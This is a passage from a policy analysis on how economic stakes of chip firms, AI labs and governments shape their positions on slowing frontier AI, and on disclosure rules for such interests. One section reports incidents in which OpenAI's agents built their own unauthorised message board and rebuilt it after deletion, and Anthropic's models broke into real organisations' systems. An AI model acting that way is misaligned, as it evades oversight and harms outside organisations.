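Chip-making states were more willing to sign than other states, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Two of the four chip-making UN members signed, compared with 18 of the other 189 members, or fewer than 10 percent. The two states with the largest stakes did not sign, which seems to support the hypothesis, but one of them, Taiwan, is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it. Its absence from an appeal addressed to UN members is therefore not evidence of its views. With only four chip-making members, a single decision would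 also have changed the result considerably. Their share would have been 25 percent if Singapore had declined, or 75 percent if Japan had joined.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore wants to harness AI but that the risks cross borders and require cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Emirati foreign minister also signed the call, although his country owns shares in three of the labs. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, signed too, although Norway's state pension fund held more than 1 percent of Nvidia at the end of 2024, a stake worth roughly $40 billion, or about 8 percent of the country's GDP.

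These governments risked little by signing, because the appeal does not ask for a slowdown. Støre came closer to asking for one in the launch statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. The text that the others signed does not include that statement. A signature is therefore evidence of a government's attitude to testing and oversight, but only weak evidence of its attitude to speed.

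Support also depended on which countries organised the declaration. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states are among the 20 signatories, so being a neighbour of the organisers predicts support far better than anything about chips. Governments with plans of their own tended not to sign. Britain preferred to work on standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested in September that France might want to launch a text rather than join one, and France later did so with the Paris Call. Jahangir and Hendrix record that Japan's prime minister pointed the UN to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles that Japan had launched.

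Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Five of them were among the 20 that had signed the September appeal. The other 15 did not sign again, though their economic stakes can hardly have changed in seven weeks. Among companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed and Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hugging Face also signed, two months after Nvidia bought it. The declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), promises common evaluation and risk management but, like the September appeal, does not commit signatories to any pace of AI development.

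### The charges against the labs

The labs are the hardest case for the hypothesis. They have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, which they can pay only if their revenue keeps growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and so will not let the companies slow down. Yet the heads of several labs called for pacing. Some critics conclude that the labs must expect to gain from pacing.

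In his CBS interview, Huang said that warnings about the end of the world made no sense to him, coming from the people who give them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He said he did not know what their motives were, and the only gain he named was relief from existing laws.

In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he said was damaging start-ups. He also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

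Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November suggested a third motive, which is to raise the company's value. A warning that a product could take over the internet is also a claim that it is powerful. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If such warnings raised that value by 1 percent, shareholders gained $17.5 billion.

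Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California safety law the company had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. That is a good reply about small start-ups, but a rival with a billion dollars in revenue and no profits would still have to comply.

The timing of the listing is consistent with either explanation. Amodei called for a slowdown two months before the sale, when doing so could still have scared off investors, and published a more definite plan in a second essay 11 days after it, when the company already had the money. A company that wanted only to sell shares would not have needed the second essay. But founders and employees usually keep most of their shares after a listing, so they still have an interest in the price.

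Huang's complaint about relief from existing laws has a basis, because Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. An agreement among labs to improve their products more slowly looks similar, whatever its purpose. Gan thinks the law could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices, but does not argue that an exemption would be harmless.

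### Why a lab might want a rule for everyone

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how a lab can race while sincerely wanting a rule against racing. In the paper's model, three labs compete for the industry's value. One winner gets half, and all three split the other half equally. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

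A lab deciding whether to delay another month weighs the danger it would avoid against what it would lose. Most of the loss comes from the chance that a rival will win the race, and a little comes from receiving money later, when it is worth less. In Gan's example of three labs, each counts only the third of the danger that falls on itself. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the month reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of risk added up over time, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule binds all three labs, none loses ground to a rival, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

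The table applies Gan's payoff formula to four situations. It sets a lab's expected payoff in the race to 100.

| Situation | Payoff of the lab that acts differently | Payoff of each other lab | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 | 75% |
| One lab slows alone | 80 | 210 | 57% |
| All follow the common rule | – | 330 | 6% |
| One lab secretly goes back to racing | 470 | 110 | About 40% |

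A lab that slows alone loses a fifth of its expected payoff, while its rivals more than double theirs. Under the common rule, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times what it is in the race. But each lab could do even better by cheating once the rule is in force, so labs would not keep a promise to follow it without inspection. It is therefore consistent for a lab to keep racing while asking for a binding rule.

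The gain depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of disaster instead of 75 percent, the common rule that is best for the labs raises each lab's payoff by only about 19 percent. If there is no danger, waiting 69 months instead of 18 lowers each lab's payoff by about 12 percent. In this model, a lab gains from a common limit only by avoiding a disaster, so a lab that privately thought AI was safe would expect to lose if it got the limit it asked for.

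That counts against the charge of ulterior motives, but the model leaves out several things a cynical lab might want, including revenue from customers. The racing labs give customers 45 percent of their compute, and the common rule would raise that to nearly 95 percent. A company like Anthropic, which has more demand than chips, could earn well from the change as long as customers kept paying for models that improved slowly.

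Fewer rivals would be another gain. With two labs instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research instead of 50, and the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent. A rule that drove the weakest lab out of business would please the other two and, in the model, make the world safer. Sacks could be right about the motive in such a case and wrong to think that it settles the matter. (Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not grow with the number of labs. The risk also rises with more labs in the calculated cases that drop this assumption.)

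Gan finds another way to end the race, though a lab that only wants to win should dislike it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule without being forced. Amodei has both a commercial reason to leave this out of his plan and a respectable one, since the findings would also reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

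The game does not include chip suppliers. Compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs decide, so a slowdown costs Nvidia nothing in the model. For a rough extension, we can assume that a supplier would also lose everything in a catastrophe and discounts later income as the labs do. At a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the common rule would leave the supplier worse off only if its business shrank by more than two thirds. At 25 percent, a fall of about a sixth would be enough, and at zero the supplier would be worse off even if orders stayed the same.

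Huang says he believes that AI carries almost no such risk. Someone who believed that would oppose a common rule whether or not he sold chips, so Huang's stake adds little to the explanation unless it helped to form the belief. It may have, since people tend to believe what suits them. The same suspicion applies to a lab leader whose company looks more important the more dangerous its product seems.

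### Oil exporters and DuPont

Saudi Arabia's record in the UN climate talks fits the hypothesis much better. Oil provides about 60 percent of the government's revenue, and for three decades Saudi negotiators have resisted limits on fossil fuels. In 1995 they disputed the UN climate scientists' finding that humans were influencing the climate. In 2018 they joined the United States, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5 degrees of warming. They have also repeatedly asked for help for oil exporters that lose income when other countries burn less oil.

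Saudi Arabia's economic stake predicts its position on climate policy because the stake is so simple. Almost any successful climate policy reduces demand for oil, the state owns most of the company that sells it, and no other Saudi export could soon replace the income. South Korea's stake in frontier AI is weaker on each point. Chip firms pay less than 12 percent of its national tax, compared with oil's 60 percent in Saudi Arabia, and they could sell many of the same chips for other uses if labs did less research.

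Even among oil exporters, economic stakes do not fully determine a country's position. Oil and gas make up more than half of Norway's goods exports, yet Norway has supported strict climate targets for years while continuing to produce both. It can better afford such targets because it has a large savings fund and gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower.

The American chemical company DuPont changed its position as its stake changed. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. When two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont fought proposals for strict regulation but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely gave up because they cost more and no customer would pay extra unless the law banned CFCs.

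In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. By then it expected regulation in the United States in any case, and an international treaty would bind its European competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont saw a chance to sell more profitable substitutes, in which it was ahead. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

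The science had also changed. British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify stopping CFC production. The company reversed its position nine days after an international panel reported ozone losses outside Antarctica. Profit is a better explanation for why DuPont could accept the evidence than for why it did so that month.

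The labs today resemble DuPont in 1986. They face a growing number of state laws, and they ask for a common rule that would also bind their competitors. Nvidia is harder to compare with DuPont, because it could not give up data centres the way DuPont gave up CFCs. But it would not need to invent a substitute, since the chips that train new models can also serve customers and run safety tests. If Nvidia came to expect a binding slowdown, the DuPont case suggests that it would stop opposing every rule and argue for one that limits research but not the growth of compute.

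### Motives, arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the 1980s, European chemical firms suspected that the American campaign against CFCs served DuPont's commercial interests. They were partly right, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Chinese state media commit the fallacy if they infer from Amodei's wish to contain China that the danger of AI is invented. So does anyone who dismisses Huang's case for testing because Nvidia sells the chips that tests run on.

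A motive matters when people have to rely on someone's word. Gan's paper discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, but this should be of little concern because readers can work through the formulas themselves. For the paper's 75 percent risk, they have to rely on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, which outsiders have no formula to check.

Probability theory shows how much a motive should count. If a witness gives a warning, the odds that the danger is real change as follows:

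**New odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)**

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that frontier AI is extremely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn in 80 percent of cases if the danger were real and in 10 percent if it were not. The expert's warning multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 9, and raises the minister's estimate to 47 percent. A lab with something to gain from alarm might also warn in 80 percent of cases if the danger were real, but in 40 percent if it were not. Its warning only doubles the odds, which raises the estimate to 18 percent. If the lab would warn whether or not the danger were real, the estimate stays at 10 percent.

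The figure never falls below 10 in these examples. A motive to raise the alarm can make a warning worthless, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety, as Huang roughly suggested on CBS. The same calculation applies to his own assurance. Nvidia earns nearly all its money from data centres and would probably call AI safe whether it was or not, so its saying so should hardly change anyone's mind.

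Statements that harm the speaker deserve more trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Such news invites lawsuits and worries customers. It may also impress investors a little, but a company could advertise its models with less risk.

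A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly also examined the OpenAI incident and published a brief on it on 21 September. OpenAI's agents had communicated through their own message board. When the company deleted the board and restarted the tests, the agents built a new one within days. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The panel sells neither chips nor models, though it presumably had to rely on OpenAI for much of its information.

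## Which disclosure rules already apply?

Companies, lobbyists and scientific advisers already have to disclose some of their interests. Most of these rules predate the debate about slowing frontier AI, and each covers a particular channel of influence, such as a private meeting with a senator or a campaign donation.

| Rule | Who must disclose | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ lobbyists | Within 45 days of starting, then every quarter | $200,000 fine; five years in prison if corrupt |
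| US securities law | Companies listed in the United States | Every quarter and year | Fines; 20 years in prison for wilful false statements |
| US campaign-finance law | Candidates, parties and political committees | Quarterly or monthly in election years | Fines; five years in prison |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that lobby EU institutions | Before certain meetings, then yearly | Removal for up to two years |
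| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People in the United States who act for foreign principals | Within 10 days, then every six months | $250,000 fine; five years in prison |
| Climate panel's conflict-of-interest policy | Leaders, authors and review editors | Before appointment, then yearly | Loss of the position |
| UN AI panel's terms of reference | Candidates and members | At nomination, then continuously | None stated |
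| UN climate conferences | People who register to attend | At registration | No fine |
| Tobacco treaty, Article 5.3 | Tobacco companies, where governments follow the guidelines | Set by each country | Set by each country |

### US lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid attempts to influence Congress and senior officials, including the president. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts such officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

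A company's quarterly lobbying report lists the total cost of its lobbying to the nearest $10,000, the lobbyists' names, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and the specific issues. A reader should be able to tell which part of a long bill the company lobbied on, so a bill number alone is not enough. But the company doesn't have to say which side it took. If Anthropic lobbied for a waiting period between models and Nvidia lobbied against it, their entries on the subject could be identical.

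Lobbying reports seldom name chief executives. In one of the guidance's examples, the head of a defence company flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The company must count the plane ticket and part of his salary as lobbying costs, but it does not list him because he spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying. Huang's bargaining with Trump over the charge on H200 sales would probably count the same way. Companies also do not report what they pay for advertisements urging voters to write to Congress, though they do report the cost of preparing the campaign plan.

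Lobbyists and their employers also report political contributions twice a year, including gifts to inaugural committees and presidential libraries, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*.

Most lobbyists seem to fill in the forms properly. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the watchdog that works for Congress, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports. But in about 22 percent, filers may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job. The audit does not look for people who never registered. Enforcement is weak. Officials referred to prosecutors 12,391 cases of missing reports from 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in only about 46 percent of those cases. Prosecutors reported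 no civil or criminal action in 2025.

### Securities filings and political donations

To protect investors, securities law requires listed companies to describe whatever could seriously reduce the value of their shares. Companies list the main risks in annual reports and update them in quarterly reports, known as 10-Qs. These filings show far more of a chip firm's stake than its lobbying reports do. They are the source for Nvidia's 93 percent dependence on data centres, for example. Nvidia's 10-Q of August 2026 also discloses guarantees that could require it to take over a data-centre lease if OpenAI failed to meet its obligations. If OpenAI got into financial trouble, Nvidia would therefore lose as a guarantor as well as a supplier.

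Nvidia lists a binding slowdown as a risk, in general terms. It warns in its August report that governments have imposed some restrictions on the hardware, software and systems used to develop frontier models, and are considering more. These could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products" and reduce the number of customers. The warning covers government rules, not a slowdown that labs choose themselves. Nvidia's annual report of early 2025 contained much the same wording, so the company did not write the warning in response to Amodei.

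The warning does not estimate the cost. A company has to describe a material risk, but usually need not say how likely it is or how much it would lose. Nvidia's report gives a figure for an export control from April 2025 because that loss had already happened. The control led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments. Investors will therefore probably learn what a slowdown costs Nvidia only after one begins.

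Nvidia's next 10-Q covers the three months to 25 October, which include the September debate. Nvidia usually files on the day it announces its results, but this time it missed the 4 December deadline (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). It now plans to file by 9 December (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*). Michelle Leder guessed in footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) that Nvidia would revise its list of risks, though mainly because of lawsuits and investigations.

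Nvidia blamed the delay of its quarterly SEC report on weaknesses in its internal controls, including senior managers' failure to report relationships that company policy required them to report, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no errors in its published accounts, but a company can disclose only the interests its managers tell it about.

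These duties also depend on where a company lists its shares. TSMC, whose shares trade in New York as well as Taipei, files an annual report with a list of risks but does not file a 10-Q. Samsung has no US listing and follows South Korean rules.

Campaign-finance rules require political committees to name donors who give more than $200 in a year. This includes super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates and may accept unlimited sums from companies, although companies may not give to federal candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, therefore had to name OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a large donor. That disclosure is useful because OpenAI's chief executive says he supports pacing. Campaigns must also name lobbyists who collect more from other donors than a threshold that the FEC, the federal election regulator,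 adjusts each year.

Donors can keep their names out of these reports by giving through non-profit organisations, which usually don't have to name them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one such organisation, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the gift is publicly known because Anthropic announced it.

### Lobbying in Brussels and on behalf of foreign governments

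Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, organisations must join the EU Transparency Register before they can meet a commissioner. They declare their aims, the EU laws they hope to influence and the approximate yearly cost of their lobbying, and lobbying firms also name their clients. Commissioners publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. If von der Leyen holds the talks on pacing that she invited the labs to, the public should learn who came and roughly what each company spends on EU lobbying. Foreign governments and their embassies are exempt unless they hire a lobbying firm or use an office without diplomatic status.

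Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the American law on foreign influence, in 1938 because it was worried about Nazi propaganda. The law applies to people in the United States who do political or publicity work at the request of a foreign government, party, company or individual. They must report their contracts, payments and activities to the Justice Department. They must also label material they distribute for the client and send the department a copy within 48 hours. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so an agent who merely fails to register is now less likely to face criminal charges.

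The Foreign Agents Registration Act largely exempts diplomats and foreign officials. It also exempts most agents of foreign companies if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires much less detail. A lobbyist for TSMC would normally use this exemption and would have to name any foreign owner with at least 20 percent of the company. Taiwan's government owns much less than that, so the lobbyist would not need to disclose its stake unless the government substantially directed or financed the company's work.

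### Conflict-of-interest rules for scientific panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after reviewers criticised it for not having one. The policy covers the people who lead the panel, write its reports or oversee their review. Before appointment, they declare any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. If a committee finds a conflict that a person cannot resolve, for example by selling shares, they normally cannot serve.

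The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy treats bias separately. A scientist who strongly believes that emissions must fall has an opinion rather than a conflict of interest, and the IPCC deals with opinions by choosing authors who disagree with each other. The same distinction would be useful in the debate about AI, where critics often describe a researcher's fear of AI as if it were a financial interest.

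The IPCC keeps its members' declarations of interests confidential, and its disclosure policy does not cover the government delegates who approve each report's summary line by line. A Saudi oil official can therefore object to a sentence about fossil fuels without declaring any interests, although the scientist who wrote it had to declare theirs.

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires every candidate to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. The 40 members must keep disclosing them during their three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

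A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next United Nations (2025) draft required disclosure but dropped the three adjectives, which may have loosened the duty. The final text does not define a conflict, appoint anyone to examine the declarations, or set a penalty for omissions.

The resolution also does not require publication. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* *Independence*, complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. A reader of the report therefore could not tell whether any author owned shares in a lab or a chip firm. It named its funders, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Japan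 is a chip-making state, so its contribution deserves the same openness as a company's would. (The article's own disclosures are more thorough. One author had served on the body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published it has also received Omidyar money.)

Some interests are public anyway. The United Nations' *FAQ* notes that Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Greater concern about AI could help such a non-profit raise money, just as less concern could help a company sell models.

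Governments also paid attention to each other's influence over the UN's scientific panel on AI. Developing countries wanted states to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The panel's findings do not need UN approval, a protection the IPCC lacks.

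### Climate conferences and the tobacco treaty

Thousands of people, often including oil company staff, attend UN climate conferences in national delegations without working for the government that nominated them. Since 2023 the organisers have asked registrants to state their affiliation and their relationship to whoever nominated them. For the 2025 conference in Brazil, they also asked participants from outside government to say who was paying for their trip and to confirm that their aims agreed with the climate treaty's. People on government badges were exempt from the new questions, so an oil company's employee could avoid them by joining a national delegation.

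Even a complete answer covers only the participant. Readers would learn that a delegate worked for Saudi Aramco, but not how much of Saudi Arabia's budget depends on oil.

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The treaty's 2008 guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, and in public where possible. They also recommend that governments make tobacco companies report their revenue, lobbying and political contributions. The guidelines are not binding, the treaty imposes no fines, and the United States never ratified it.

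The guidelines also advise a government that owns a tobacco company to treat it like any other, to separate the officials who manage it from those who make health policy, and to keep the company's representatives out of treaty delegations. China has a large state tobacco monopoly, and Japan owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. Since 2018 the treaty's members have asked one another to confirm that they took these rules into account when choosing their delegates.

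UN bodies treat the AI industry very differently from the tobacco industry. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched an AI commission in July whose founding members include people from Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Stokel-Walker. Including them makes sense because governments need to know what happens inside AI labs, whereas health ministries need little from cigarette makers. But for the same reason, the strictest disclosure rules would be hard to copy for AI without losing information.

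### Three events of September 2026

Bae wrote on 16 September that South Korea could not risk slowing down. Two days later, Huang told CBS that the world should develop AI as fast as it can. Later that month, President Milei of Argentina spoke at the UN against government control of AI innovation.

| Rule | Huang's interview | Bae's post | Milei's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports | Nvidia's total costs and topics for the quarter | Nothing | Nothing |
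| Securities filings | Nvidia's revenue by business, and Huang's shares | Nothing about the state's income | Nothing about the state's income |
| Campaign-finance reports | Huang's political donations | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU Transparency Register | Nvidia's approximate lobbying costs in Brussels, if registered | Nothing | Nothing |
| FARA | Nothing | Any American firm that South Korea pays to promote its views | Any American firm that Argentina pays to promote its views |
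| Scientific panels' rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Climate-conference and tobacco rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these rules applied to the interview itself. American law does not count statements made on television or through another mass medium as lobbying contacts, according to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*. The reasoning is that everyone can see who is speaking. Viewers knew that Huang ran a chip company, but probably not that he owned around 3.5 percent of it in 2025, a stake worth about $35 billion for every trillion dollars of Nvidia's market value. Companies list such holdings in a yearly statement to shareholders, and executives must normally report buying or selling shares within two business days.

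A bank analyst who discusses Nvidia's shares on television has to disclose owning any. Huang had no such duty when he discussed what governments should do about AI, though government policy could affect the value of his holding much more than an analyst's opinion could. No rule requires Nvidia to publish what Huang tells Trump in private, or its own estimate of what a slowdown would cost.

Almost none of the rules in the table cover Bae's post, because he is a foreign official who wrote on social media and was not addressing American policymakers. South Korea's own ethics law requires ministers to publish their assets every year and to sell, or hand over to a trust, any large holdings of shares connected with their work. Readers can therefore check whether Bae might profit personally, but nothing obliged him to mention his country's much larger stake. The figures on chip exports, corporate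 tax and the pension fund's shares are public, but they come from different institutions, and readers have to know that they are relevant.

Milei's speech came with even less disclosure. The UN General Assembly's rules of procedure require governments to submit their delegates' names before a session, but not to declare any interests. If Argentina paid an American firm to distribute the speech, the firm would have to label the copies and file one with the Justice Department, but Milei could read the same text aloud at the UN without doing either. A 2003 Argentine decree requires the president and ministers to record meetings with people who represent private interests, so those records might show a visit from OpenAI about the data-centre project it hopes to join in Argentina. Someone listening to the speech at the UN would have had to look up the Argentine records to find out.

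### Whether states must declare their own stakes

None of the nine rules requires a state to declare its own economic stake when it takes a position. States wrote most of the rules and generally left themselves out. The rules apply to companies, to agents a government hires, or to individuals.

A conflict of interest in the usual sense also requires a duty to be impartial. IPCC authors have that duty, but foreign ministers do not, because other countries expect them to pursue their own country's advantage. This may explain why negotiators have not demanded declarations of interest from one another, but it does not help anyone judge how far a government's warning or reassurance reflects what it earns.

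Trade law comes somewhat closer, because members of the World Trade Organization must regularly report the subsidies they give to particular industries, which would include much of Japan's support for Rapidus. But these reports follow a fixed timetable, often arrive late, and aren't linked to speeches about AI. They also cover payments to an industry, while a government's stake in fast AI growth consists mostly of income such as taxes and dividends.

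The UN climate convention gives some states a reason to disclose their economic stake voluntarily. Its members must consider the needs of countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels, such as Saudi Arabia. Countries that hope for compensation have an incentive to declare a large stake, and may exaggerate it. South Korea had no such incentive in September, because nobody was offering to pay for lost chip sales.

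## How could economic stakes be disclosed?

A government or company could attach a short statement of its economic stake to any position it takes on slowing frontier AI. The statement with Huang's CBS interview would have mentioned Nvidia's dependence on data centres, and the one with Bae's post would have mentioned South Korea's chip exports. Such statements would be easy to write, but they might not help. In several experiments, people gave worse advice after disclosing a stake in it.

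### How disclosure changes advice

The best-known of these experiments used jars of coins. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the results, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes the method in detail. The 147 participants, all students, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars from about a metre away for ten seconds and guessed its value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

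Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more the further a guess exceeded the true value. Half of the groups with advisers paid for high guesses received a warning about this incentive, in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
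|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50. The warned estimators' average guess looks almost perfect only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Their individual guesses were more scattered and further from the true values than those of unwarned estimators. They also earned less, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

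Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less obliged to be fair once they have warned the listener, an effect called moral licensing. Similarly, in the AI debate, a chief executive whose audience has just read what a slowdown would cost his company might argue harder to offset their skepticism and feel justified in doing so.

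A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who stood to gain from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to disclose their interest in their own handwriting. A later replication again found more biased advice under disclosure but little or no effect on how listeners used the advice. In the original and the replication combined, disclosure left listeners financially worse off.

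Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can build a reputation, when listeners can punish them, or when a professional norm puts clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying too easy to detect, because advisers gave answers they knew to be wrong. Real advisers often believe their own biased advice. (Cain has a reputation to defend here, as a co-author of the original experiments. The article declares no conflicts of interest.)

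The reply seems right about forecasts of AI risk. Nobody knows how large the risk is, so Amodei and Huang can each sincerely hold the view that suits their company. Claims about orders or tax revenue are easier to check, and a false one could damage a speaker's reputation within a year.

### Payments to doctors

Laws that make drug companies disclose what they pay doctors offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Massachusetts adopted such a rule in 2009. Chao and Larkin compared doctors at its academic medical centres with similar doctors in four other states, and estimate that the Massachusetts doctors wrote 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs, a fall of about 4 percent, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Their paper, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, finds that the effect began before the state released any data. Patients' reactions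 to the data therefore cannot have caused it, and some doctors probably changed their habits to avoid looking biased. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared counties along the state's borders and also found fewer prescriptions, in all three classes of drugs studied.

The national law, known as the Sunshine Act, seems to have had weaker effects. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that four large drug companies bought meals for fewer doctors, but its main analysis showed no significant change in travel payments. In 2021 the law also began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this raised the share of cheaper generic drugs in their prescriptions by only 0.23 percentage points.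 The share was already about 85 percent, which left limited room for improvement.

Disclosure had the least effect on the doctors with the most to disclose. In Massachusetts, those who accepted the most meals did not change their prescriptions. Nationally, doctors who received more than $50,000 a year kept receiving as much or more, according to Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*.

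The three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* suggest that disclosure works best when people can avoid the conflict. A doctor can refuse a lunch and so have nothing to report. A minister can sell shares in SK Hynix, and a member of a scientific panel can turn down a consulting fee from a lab. But Nvidia cannot stop selling chips, and South Korea cannot quickly replace half its exports. For stakes like these, disclosure can only inform the audience, so the design of the statement matters more.

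### Who would disclose what

The rule below is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who files? | Chip firms, labs, states and campaign groups that take a position on a slowdown, and experts who advise governments on one |
| Which interests count? | Income, shares, customers, investments, donations, licences, aid, and access to models or data |
| Above what size? | $1,000 for a person; 1 percent of income or exports for an organisation or state |
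| How often? | Every year, with each new position, and within 30 days of a large change |
| Who checks? | An independent body that compares what both sides of a deal report |

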